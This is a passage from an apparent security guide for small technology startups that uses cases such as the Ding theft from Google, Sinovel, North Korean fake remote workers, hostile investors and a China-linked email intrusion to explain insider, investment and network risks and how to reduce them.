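Google had most of the defences that security advisers recommend. Only staff whose jobs required the files could open them. Everyone used two-factor authentication, and both software and human analysts reviewed logins and building access. The company limited network access for employees who travelled to China, and its system raised an alert if someone's badge and login appeared in different places. Ding got past these defences without advanced technical skill. His job gave him access to the files, and he copied 1,255 documents over 346 days, an average of fewer than four a day, which hardly looks like bulk copying. In December 2023, while he was in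 China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office on three separate days at his request.

Google had its best chance to stop him that month. Ding uploaded more files from China on about 2 December. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything. Google apparently did not check his earlier uploads at that point. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which means he did it after signing. Google searched his history only on about 29 December, when it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's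 chief executive. He already had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and FBI agents searched his home the day before the flight.

#### What the courts decided

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

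The ruling depended on when Ding formed his intent. Chhabria had decided earlier in the case that a theft can count as economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored it, Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still had to show what Ding intended when he stole the files. They told the jury that he stole them between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, and included an application to a talent programme in Shanghai and a plan to sell services to government agencies. By that autumn, Chhabria wrote, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). As the law now stands,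 the best-known case of AI theft for China is therefore one of ordinary trade secret theft.

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, and he is appealing. The engineer who stole missile-detection secrets received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October 2026. His sentence and the sanctions came more than four years after the first upload, far too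 late to help a startup that has lost its only product.

#### Alerts, access and the leaver's checklist

A small company can buy monitoring software much like Google's, but it should set the alerts differently. An alert based on the volume of copying would catch someone taking the example company's 14 gigabytes of weights but miss the laboratory results, which might fit in one spreadsheet. An alert on any upload from a work laptop to a personal account would catch both, and in a company of 15 people there would be few enough false alarms for someone to ask about each one. Neither alert would catch an employee who photographs the screen.

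After the first alert, the firm should also search everything the person has copied over the past year. In Ding's case, that search on 8 December would have found hundreds of files before he downloaded them to his own computer.

People often take material around the time they resign. The agrochemical employee allegedly copied files to a memory card after he resigned and bought a one-way ticket to China, and police stopped him before he could board. A short leaver's checklist covers most of what a startup can do:

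- On the day somebody gives notice, review at least 12 months of their uploads and downloads.
- End their access to critical assets that day. Email can stay open until they leave.
- Change shared passwords and cancel access keys, since these may still work after the company closes the person's account.
- Collect laptops, badges, samples and notebooks, and remove company files from personal devices.
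- Remind them in writing what they must keep confidential, and ask where they are going. They may refuse to answer.
- Keep their laptop unwiped and their logs intact for at least six months, in case a question comes up later.

Ding finished the main uploads nearly eight months before he resigned, so cutting his access on the day he gave notice would have been too late to stop them, though the 12-month review would have exposed him. The checklist also can't recover know-how, because an engineer who remembers which 40 experiments failed takes that knowledge to the next job, usually lawfully.

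### Sinovel and American Superconductor

The Chinese turbine maker Sinovel recruited an unhappy engineer at one of its suppliers. Dejan Karabasevic worked in Austria for American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that supplied the control systems for Sinovel's turbines. American Superconductor had demoted him and his marriage was failing, according to press accounts of his trial. Sinovel, which owed the company more than $100 million for goods already delivered, offered him a lucrative contract. In March 2011 he downloaded the source code from a company computer in Wisconsin, then helped adapt it so Sinovel could run its turbines without buying more American Superconductor systems. American Superconductor's engineers found the copied code in a Chinese turbine that June. An Austrian court jailed Karabasevic the same year, and a US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018.

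American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, according to NPSA. The stolen code alone was probably not worth that much. Sinovel provided more than two-thirds of the company's revenue, and the shares collapsed in April 2011, when American Superconductor announced that Sinovel was refusing deliveries. Nobody had discovered the theft yet. The code let Sinovel stop buying from American Superconductor, and losing its main customer nearly destroyed the company. Sinovel later received the maximum fine of $1.5 million and agreed to pay $57.5 million in restitution.

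NPSA recommends finding out why an employee's behaviour has changed, for instance after a conflict at work or a drop in performance, and offering support. In a small company this may mean a loan, some time off or an honest conversation about a lost promotion. Such support is worth offering for its own sake, but personal troubles predict theft very badly. Nearly everyone who goes through a divorce or a demotion steals nothing, and staff who think the founder is watching them for signs of unhappiness will hide those signs. Changing people's access whenever their job changes is less intrusive. If Karabasevic's new post gave him no reason to open the source code, the company could have removed that access without knowing anything about his marriage.

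### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which says the accused engineer, Alfozan, had no authority to enter that room. Investigators allege that he had asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat, and that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a "continuous audio recorder". On 5 October he allegedly went into the room and seemed to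 look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identity card. The FBI says that he, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

Alfozan's lawyer replied in a court filing that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files found on his computer. He was free on a $1 million bond in late November, and the court had set a hearing for 3 December on the prosecutors' request to revoke it, according to IANS. A journalist or a jealous colleague might also hide a recorder, so the device alone isn't evidence of espionage.

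No control on files can stop a hidden recorder. OpenAI's staff found this one quickly, about two days after somebody installed it. A startup in a shared building can lock its meeting room, keep out unaccompanied visitors and occasionally check behind the screen. These precautions don't stop people who are entitled to attend a meeting from recording it on their phones.

### Workers hired under false names

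North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad, mostly to earn money for a government under sanctions. The worker borrows or steals an American's identity and builds an online profile around it. After a video interview, the employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there plugs it in and installs remote-control software, so the worker in China or Russia seems to log in from an American home. The worker does the job, sometimes quite well, and most of the pay goes to the North Korean state.

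Christina Chapman kept more than 90 such laptops at a house in Arizona. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and earned over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

Some of these workers also steal. Prosecutors alleged in 2025 that one had accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. In January that year, the FBI warned that workers were copying companies' source code and demanding a ransom once discovered. Small firms are exposed because they hire remotely and give new engineers wide access. In 2022 a North Korean working remotely for a blockchain company in Atlanta allegedly stole about $740,000 in digital currency, and another allegedly took about $175,000 from a company in Serbia, in both cases after gaining the employer's trust.

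In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired an impostor who had passed its ordinary checks. It had interviewed the applicant four times by video, compared the applicant's face with the photograph provided, and run a background check. The background check found no problems because the applicant was using the identity of a real person with a clean record. The photograph was a stock image altered with AI. When the new laptop arrived, the worker began loading malware onto it, and KnowBe4's security team isolated the machine within about half an hour. New employees there start with very limited access, and the company reported no loss of data.

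The example company could ask a new remote engineer to collect the laptop in person and show a passport. If that is impossible, it should send the laptop only to the address on the engineer's identity documents. It should find referees' phone numbers itself, since a fraudulent applicant can supply a friend's. It should also block unapproved remote-control software. These steps would stop most false hires, but not one with a committed helper. For example, two Americans who pleaded guilty in 2025 had taken employers' drug tests on behalf of overseas workers.

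### Matching the checks to the role

NPSA advises companies to assess the risk of each role before deciding how thoroughly to check the person who fills it. A founder can do this by asking what someone in the role could take alone, and how soon anyone would notice. At the example company, the three engineers with access to the weights could take almost everything in 20 minutes. The laboratory manager could take the results. The person who handles accounts could take neither the weights nor the results, but could redirect a payment. An IT contractor who visits twice a month may hold the administrator's password and so need the same level of checking as the three engineers, though many startups wouldn't think to check a contractor.

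The company then checks everyone's identity and takes up a reference. For the few high-risk roles, it might also confirm degrees and past jobs, ask about outside work and other directorships, and, where the law allows, check criminal and financial records. This costs perhaps a few hundred pounds per person. Founders should go through the same checks, partly because they have the widest access and partly so that staff resent the checks less.

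Screening starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, and NPSA calls it a "snapshot". Ding worked at Google for three years before the first upload. For the highest-risk assets, a company can require two people to approve access, as Anthropic does for its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily. Ding would have found that harder to get round than any interview question. But if only three people are qualified to approve access, work stops when two of them are on holiday, so the example company might apply the rule only to copying the full weights off its servers.

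### Do these measures become suspicion by nationality?

A founder who reads about Ding, Xu and the talent programmes may conclude that the simplest precaution is to avoid hiring Chinese engineers. Critics of counterintelligence campaigns say general warnings have this effect whatever officials intend, and they cite the China Initiative.

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. It soon began charging university scientists with hiding Chinese affiliations or funding. In 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, only a quarter of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants lived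 in China, out of prosecutors' reach, and some cases were still open. The cases against scientists are harder to excuse. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job before a judge acquitted him in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, had found no sign of racial bias in the department's decisions but accepted that the initiative's name and the grouping of cases under it had contributed to a perception of bias.

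In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the initiative's last months and just after it ended. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% intended to avoid applying for more. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. Still, 89% of the scientists surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so the country risked driving away people who wanted to help it. Their loss would directly affect startups, since the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than from the United States.

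Ding's case raised the same worry. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let it go to trial, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

Both views came up at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2026, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment. John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Some witnesses and lawmakers argued that broad measures against people of Chinese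 descent would themselves weaken American security. The two positions are compatible, since Shedd's account could be entirely right and still give a founder no reason to distrust a particular engineer.

Nationality is a poor filter for hiring, even if the risk of theft differs greatly between groups. It may carry some information. If China and Iran put pressure on citizens abroad, as US officials warn, those citizens face a risk that others don't. But suppose a company hires 1,000 engineers, and the 100 from one country each have a 0.5% chance of stealing, five times the 0.1% chance for the rest. The company should expect 0.5 thefts from that group and 0.9 from everyone else. Excluding the group would still leave nearly two-thirds of the expected thefts, and would turn away about 199 honest engineers for each theft prevented.

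The filter would also have missed several of the people described here. Karabasevic was Serbian, and North Korean workers pose as Americans. Peter Williams, an Australian who ran a division of a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing hacking tools and selling them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that the United States sanctioned in February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Anthony Levandowski took Google's secrets when he left for Uber, another Californian company, and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, longer than Ding's sentence, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020).

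Defenders of screening reply that checks are fair if they depend on the role and apply to everyone in it. NPSA's booklet meets much of that standard, since it ties screening to a role-based assessment and covers permanent, temporary and contract staff. But its list of possible checks includes "nationality and immigration status" separately from the right to work, so nationality must serve some other purpose. The booklet doesn't explain what an employer should do with the answer. A company could ask every candidate the same question and still disadvantage those of certain nationalities.

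An employer sometimes has a legal reason to ask about nationality. US export rules can require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside its own office. Otherwise, rejecting people because of their nationality is likely to be unlawful. Britain's Equality Act covers nationality. The main American ban on national-origin discrimination applies to companies with 15 or more employees, which includes the example company, and another statute covers smaller ones. The example company could therefore wait until it has made an offer before asking about nationality, record the legal reason, and keep the answer away from whoever decides on access. It could ask each of the three people who can open the weights about outside jobs, undisclosed payments and pressure on relatives. An engineer whose parents have had a visit from officials at home is much more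 likely to tell a founder who has asked everyone the same question.

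## How investors and buyers can extract technology, and how to raise money safely

Investors can ask a startup directly for information that a spy might spend months recruiting an engineer to get. Honest investors need to know how a product works, who built it and what could go wrong, and they want more detail as a deal progresses. A hostile investor can ask the same questions, get the answers and leave without investing any money.

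### From the first pitch to a board seat

A funding round usually begins with a short meeting and a set of slides. The example company's slides would show which proteins its model designs well, who its leading engineers are and how much money it needs. A hostile investor could use them to work out whom to recruit and roughly when the company will run out of cash. A founder with three months' money left will answer questions they would refuse if they had enough for eighteen.

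An interested investor then carries out due diligence, the checks one party makes on another before a deal. The company opens a data room, an online folder containing its accounts, contracts, patent applications and technical documents, and the investor's experts interview its engineers. This stage suits a thief best, because the investor sees so much before committing any money. ODNI's July 2024 bulletin, *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*, reports that some American and European firms have alleged that China-based investors made them offers, obtained proprietary data through due diligence and then withdrew. ODNI doesn't name the firms. A withdrawal alone is weak evidence of theft, since investors turn down most of the companies they examine.

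An investor who does pay usually gets information rights, which are contractual rights to see regular accounts and budgets and sometimes to inspect records. A larger investor may also get a board seat or the right to send an observer, who can't vote but reads the same papers as the directors. At the example company, those papers would cover failed experiments, talks with customers and next year's research.

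An investor who owns 10% of a company can't give its founders orders, but can pressure them with a veto over new share issues or a sale, which investors often negotiate. If the company runs short of money, the investor could block anyone else from investing in it or buying it until the founders agree to, say, a joint venture in the investor's country.

Investors also get to know a startup's employees. In 2023 the chief executive of an American startup told Congress that some China-based venture capital firms may pay startups' employees for technology and then fund Chinese competitors to sell it. The startup was then suing defendants in China for trade secret theft, so the executive had first-hand knowledge of the problem but also a stake in the argument.

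### How the source of the money stays hidden

The simplest way for an investor to avoid attention is to buy a minority stake rather than the whole company. A 10% stake may not need government approval, but it can still come with information rights and a board observer seat.

A venture capital fund's managers choose its investments, but limited partners supply most of the money. The startup deals with the managers and may never learn who the limited partners are, because funds normally keep their names confidential. Most limited partners are institutions such as pension funds and universities, which have no interest in any one startup's secrets. ODNI accepts that some are "truly passive" but warns that others can influence decisions or see proprietary data.

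A state can also send money through an intermediary, such as a fund in the United States or a third country, so that the founder sees only a familiar name and nationality. A shell company, which exists only to hold shares or money, can hide the owner completely if it is in a place with no public register of owners.

Ownership percentages can mislead even a founder who traces the whole chain. Suppose a state-owned company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. The Singapore firm supplies 40% of the money in an American fund, and the fund buys 15% of the example company. The state-owned company's financial interest is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15, or 3.6%, which looks harmless. But its 60% stake gives it control of the Singapore firm. If the Singapore firm has a side agreement to receive the fund's reports on the companies it invests in, the state-owned company can read them all. The founder needs to ask who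 owns each link in the chain, who can give it instructions, and who sees its information.

### Smiths (Harlow): technology first, payment later

Smiths (Harlow), a British precision engineering company, agreed an £8 million deal with China's Future Aerospace in October 2017. After receiving the first £3 million, it shared sensitive details and committed to train Future Aerospace's engineers, according to NPSA's guidance for investors. The companies had signed several technology-transfer agreements, under which Smiths revealed technology in return for part of the sale price, so the buyer began to receive the technology before it owned the company.

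The takeover never closed. Press reports in January 2020 said that Future Aerospace had withdrawn, citing difficulties with approval in China, and had not paid the rest. Smiths had meanwhile lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers, reportedly because of its Chinese links. By February 2020 it was facing administration, the British procedure in which an insolvency specialist takes control of a company that can't pay its debts. Smiths blamed Future Aerospace, which it accused of stealing its intellectual property and reneging on the deal. Harlow Engineering Limited, which traded as Smiths Harlow, went into administration on 2 March 2022, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2022). By then the pandemic had also hurt aerospace suppliers, so the failed deal may not have been the only cause.

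Most of the published account comes from the seller, Smiths. China had tightened its controls on foreign takeovers shortly before the deal, so Future Aerospace's explanation could be true. Smiths would have been just as badly off with an honest buyer whose government refused permission, because Smiths couldn't take back what it had taught the buyer.

The order of payments gave even an honest buyer a reason to abandon the deal. Suppose the know-how was worth £6 million to Future Aerospace and the rest of the company £2 million. Before any transfer, the buyer would be paying £8 million for £8 million of value. Once it had all the know-how for £3 million, it would have to pay another £5 million for something worth £2 million, so it would save £3 million by walking away. A seller can avoid this by never letting the unpaid part of the price exceed the value of what the buyer has yet to receive.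 In this example, Smiths could have charged £6 million for the know-how, or kept it until the sale closed. It could also have asked the buyer to deposit more than £3 million with a neutral third party, which Smiths would keep if the deal failed for any reason, including a refusal by Beijing.

No payment schedule would have saved the military licence. Before signing anything with a foreign buyer, a company with defence customers should ask those customers and the licensing authority about the buyer.

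### The American warning and IDG Capital

The US counterintelligence center issued the July 2024 bulletin with another ODNI office and the investigative services of the Air Force and Navy. Michael Casey, then the center's director, said that hostile states were still using early investments in American startups to get confidential data, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups About Investment* (2024). One of the bulletin's examples, an unnamed British firm left facing bankruptcy after a Chinese buyer abandoned a takeover, closely matches Smiths (Harlow), so the British and American warnings appear to rest partly on the same case.

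The agencies list five warning signs:

- complex ownership, including shell companies and separate entities run by the same people
- investment through intermediaries
- investment through limited partners
- intrusive requests for sensitive data before any money arrives
- offers to struggling companies that would exchange intellectual property for cash

They concede that some of these are "also routine legal tactics", so honest investors use them too. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 1 in 100 foreign investors who approach startups is hostile, and that 80% of hostile investors and 40% of honest ones use an offshore company. Among 1,000 investors, 8 hostile ones and 396 honest ones would have an offshore company, so finding one raises the chance of hostility only from 1% to 2%. Now suppose that half of hostile investors, but only 1% of honest ones, ask for a copy of the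 model weights before making an offer. Then 5 hostile investors and about 10 honest ones would ask, so anyone who asks has a one in three chance of being hostile. A founder can probably learn more from what investors ask for than from how they arrange their companies.

The agencies also cite IDG Capital, a venture capital firm with an office in Beijing that has invested in more than 1,600 companies. The Pentagon had put IDG on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. IDG denied being a Chinese military company and said that nobody had consulted it beforehand, according to the South China Morning Post's *IDG Capital works to rebut US ‘confusion’ over its inclusion*. The Pentagon removed the firm in December 2024 "based on current information", according to the US Department of Defense's *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024). IDG welcomed the removal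 as an "important correction", Bloomberg's *IDG Capital Dropped From Pentagon’s China List* (2024) reports.

ODNI's archived bulletin still cites the listing as a concern, so a founder who relied on it could turn away an investor for an outdated reason. A founder could just as easily accept an investor who has been listed since the founder last checked. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to the list and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Founders should check the current list when talks begin and again just before they sign.

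### Pitch competitions

Some startups reveal their technology before anyone has offered to invest. Organisations tied to the Chinese government or Communist Party have run pitch competitions in American, Canadian and other cities for several years, according to *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups*, the September 2025 joint bulletin from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and US agencies. Winners may get a paid trip to China to compete for cash, subsidies and investment.

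The China Association for Science and Technology, which describes itself as a bridge between the Communist Party and the country's scientists, is an important organiser of pitch competitions. Its annual competition has received more than 7,400 pitches since 2016, and it says the 2024 contest collected 2,032 projects from 50 countries. The host of a 2023 online competition in Atlanta wrote on a Chinese website that the event would "attract overseas talent" to China. Some of the American finalists pitched projects on semiconductors and intelligent transistors.

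These figures measure recruitment rather than theft. The two countries' agencies don't name a startup that lost its technology by entering a contest, and many governments openly court foreign founders. The agencies have better grounds for concern about what organisers ask for. Some require applicants to give details of their patents, finances and marketing strategy. In 2024 a Chinese city government held contests in several Western countries and accepted only pitches that matched seven technologies in its industrial plans. It pressed the winners to set up a business in the city and to provide detailed banking and passport data before they could receive their awards. A business in China would also be subject to local laws that can compel it to share data.

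The agencies advise startups to find out who runs a competition, read everything they would have to sign, and consider filing for patents before they pitch, since public disclosure can make an invention unpatentable. Patents suit a device that a competitor could buy and take apart better than they suit the example company's laboratory results, because patent offices publish applications, usually after 18 months. The company should therefore leave those results out of its pitch.

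### Checking investors and disclosing in stages

The steps that ODNI recommends for dealing with investors fit into a short procedure that a founder can follow without a security team:

1. Trace the owners and the money. Ask for a chart of ownership up to named people or governments, and a written statement of where the money for this investment comes from. Check the names against company registers, sanctions lists and export-control lists. Call founders the investor has backed before, including one whose company failed. A fund may properly refuse to name its limited partners, but it should be willing to state whether any of them will receive technical information.
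2. Set red lines before talks begin. Write down what no investor may see, who can approve an exception, and what to answer when somebody asks. Using the same list for every investor makes an unusual request easier to recognise, and means that founders don't have to judge people by nationality.
3. Disclose in stages. Release each set of information only after the investor has taken a further step towards the deal. Many venture capital firms won't sign a confidentiality agreement before a first meeting, because they see competing companies every week, so the first set should contain nothing secret.
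4. Write contract terms that a court in the investor's country will enforce. They should limit who may see the data, forbid passing it to the investor's other companies, and require its return or deletion if the deal fails.

The fourth step needs a lawyer who knows the law of the investor's country. A British court judgment may be hard to enforce against a company whose assets are all in China. An arbitration clause is often better, because China and more than 170 other states have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration can cost more than a startup can afford, and an award can't make a leaked secret confidential again. The first three steps matter more because they are meant to prevent the loss.

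The example company might divide its information like this:

| Stage | What the investor has done | What the company shows | What it keeps back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First meeting | Introduced itself | Published results, the team, the market | Customer names and all unpublished results |
| After checks | Identified its owners and signed a confidentiality agreement | Laboratory success rates, summary accounts, a demonstration on the company's own computer | Protein sequences, code, failed experiments |
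| After agreeing terms | Signed a term sheet, a short document with the price and main conditions | Contracts and staff agreements; an independent expert may inspect code and laboratory records in the office | Model weights, and copies of the code and records |
| After payment | Paid in full | Quarterly accounts and board papers, with technical details in a separate annex | Model weights, sequences, training code |

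The independent expert can check the company's claims without giving the investor the secrets, so an honest investor doesn't have to take those claims on trust. Suppose the company reports laboratory results for 400 designed proteins. The investor picks 20 at random, and the expert compares those results with the original laboratory records and tells the investor whether they match, without revealing any protein sequences. If the company had invented 10% of its results, the expert would have a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one false report.

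Investors have their own reasons to take part in these checks. NPSA's guidance for them suggests asking whether a startup has identified its most valuable assets, who on its board is responsible for security, and whether other investors could obstruct a later funding round or sale. It recommends checking those co-investors' reputations, sources of funds and unexpected political or military ties. An early investor who makes these checks can do some of the vetting that a 15-person company has no time for. The founder still has to vet that investor, because they might use the same questions to find out what is worth stealing.

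### What governments can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review purchases that give a foreign buyer control of any American business. It can also review smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. For example, it could review a 10% stake that comes with an observer seat in a company that makes export-controlled sensors.

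Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS requires one for certain investments in companies that develop critical technologies, which the rules define mainly through export-control lists. It also requires one when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that buys a substantial interest in a company in any of the three sensitive groups. The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice leads to a review of up to 45 days and, if necessary, an investigation of up to 45 more. If CFIUS refers the case to the president, the president has 15 days to decide.

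The UK's National Security and Investment Act requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire control of a company that does particularly sensitive work in any of 17 areas, including artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, synthetic biology and defence. The duty starts with deals that would take a buyer's holding above 25%, and it applies to British buyers too. The example company's protein work would probably count as synthetic biology. A notified deal can't close until the government clears it, as White & Case's *UK FDI* explains, and a deal that closes without the required approval is legally void. Ministers can also review smaller stakes that give material influence, and purchases of assets such as intellectual property. The Act came into force in 2022, too late for Smiths (Harlow), but ministers could now examine technology-transfer agreements like the ones that company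 signed.

| | CFIUS, 2025 | UK Act, April 2025 to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filings | 347 (207 notices, 140 declarations) | 1,324 |
| Mandatory filings | 51 of the declarations | 1,135 |
| Detailed investigations | 114 | 60 |
| Allowed with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Blocked | 2, by the president | 1 |

The American total rose from 325 in 2024 but remained below the 2022 peak of 440, according to Mayer Brown's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy in 2025* (2026). The British total rose by about 15%, while final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or block it, fell from 17 to nine, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The two countries' figures aren't directly comparable, because Britain requires filings for far more deals. The number of blocked deals understates CFIUS's effect, because buyers abandoned seven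 more after CFIUS found no way to remove the security risk or proposed conditions they wouldn't accept.

CFIUS's conditions resemble strict versions of terms a founder could negotiate privately. They include bans on transferring certain trade secrets, separate computer networks, limits on communication with the foreign investor, and advance approval of visits by foreign nationals. Some companies must also pay for outside audits and appoint a government-approved security officer, which would be a heavy fixed cost for a company of 15 people. British conditions also include information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data, according to Katten.

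Neither system can replace a founder's own checks. CFIUS identified thousands of potential deals in 2025 that nobody had reported to it, looked into 90 and requested filings for nine. Most of the others were probably harmless or outside its powers, but a startup can't assume that CFIUS has examined its investor. If a hostile investor takes the contents of a data room and leaves without investing, there may be no investment for either government to review.

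### Do screening and suspicion starve startups of capital?

Critics say that screening delays deals that startups need quickly and discourages foreign investment. In Britain 98.9% of transactions went ahead without intervention, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), so the government rarely stops a proposed investment. But the official figures leave out deals that were never proposed, because the investor chose a country with lighter screening or the founder never replied to a Chinese fund.

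Delay is easier to measure. The law firm Paul, Weiss says complex British cases take three and a half to four months, though it also gives a figure of 110 working days, which would be closer to five months. If the example company spends £130,000 a month, a four-month wait costs it £520,000 that it may not have. In the United States, gaps in government funding paused CFIUS's review deadlines for more than 120 days in total. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that parties withdrew and refiled 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023. Each new notice starts a new review. A large company can wait this long, but a startup may have to accept a worse offer from somebody who doesn't need approval.

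Both governments are trying to reduce the burden. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the US Treasury expects to introduce a fast track in 2027 for foreign investors it has vetted in advance. It is meant for investors who file often, so it would help a large allied fund more than an individual making a first investment. Goodwin reports that British ministers have proposed narrowing the duty to notify AI deals while widening it for data centres.

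Security officials reply that the wrong early investor can cost a startup more money than it brings. US agencies that award small-business research grants under two large federal programmes must now assess applicants for foreign risk, and a startup can lose government contracts or funding because of who owns part of it. NPSA warns founders that early partners may affect who will do business with them later. The clearest example is Smiths (Harlow), which reportedly lost its military licence because of its links to the buyer.

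This reply is convincing when a startup has a choice of investors. Suppose the example company can raise £3 million from a fund with unclear owners or £2.5 million from a well-known one, for the same share of the company. If taking the first fund's money creates a 20% chance of losing a later £4 million grant, the expected cost is £800,000, more than the extra £500,000 the fund offers. But if no other fund will invest and the company would otherwise close, it would lose the grant anyway by turning the money down. The founders could then reasonably accept the investment, provided the law allows it, and offer shares without a board seat or access to technical information. Some honest investors will also refuse those terms, so a refusal doesn't prove bad intent.

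## How spies get in through networks and software suppliers

A hacker can copy a company's files from another country, without recruiting an engineer or posing as an investor. Most intrusions go through similar stages. The hacker first gets into one machine or account, often through a flaw in software exposed to the internet or with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page. This initial access rarely reaches anything valuable, so the hacker uses it to steal more credentials (passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in). A criminal may then move quickly, but a spy usually tries to stay hidden to steal future research too. The spy searches for the right files or emails and sends them out in a way that looks like normal business activity. A company that fails to notice one stage can still stop the theft at a later one.

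### How UNC6508 read researchers' email

In *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) of Google describe one case from beginning to end. A China-linked group, which Google calls UNC6508, broke into medical research institutions in the United States and Canada. The targets included universities, hospitals and military health institutions, which together employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on research.

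In September 2023, the hackers got into a medical research university's server running REDCap, a web program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. Google couldn't confirm how they got in, but the group looked for old versions of REDCap at several institutions. Administrators can keep these running beside the new version. REDCap's makers fixed several critical flaws during 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected*, but an old version would still have contained them.

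Three months later the hackers installed malware that recorded the username and password of everyone who logged in to REDCap. The malware copied itself into each new version of REDCap, so updating the software did not remove it. The hackers collected passwords for more than a year. Some of these also worked for an administrator account on the university's wider network, which gave the hackers control of the university's email system.

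They then created a mail rule that checked messages staff sent or received against a list of words and addresses, and secretly forwarded a copy of each match to a Gmail account. Administrators normally use such rules for purposes like stopping staff from emailing out patient records. The university's own email system now found and forwarded the emails, so the hackers no longer had to search mailboxes or run malware to get them out. They logged in through American internet addresses, including that of a hijacked router, so an alert for foreign logins would have missed them.

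Most terms on the list concerned defence and technology, including artificial intelligence, drones and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The list also included chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province beginning in July 2025. The hackers misspelled several terms and named the rule "Patroit", so a person probably maintained the list by hand. The activity at the university continued until November 2025, 26 months after the first break-in.

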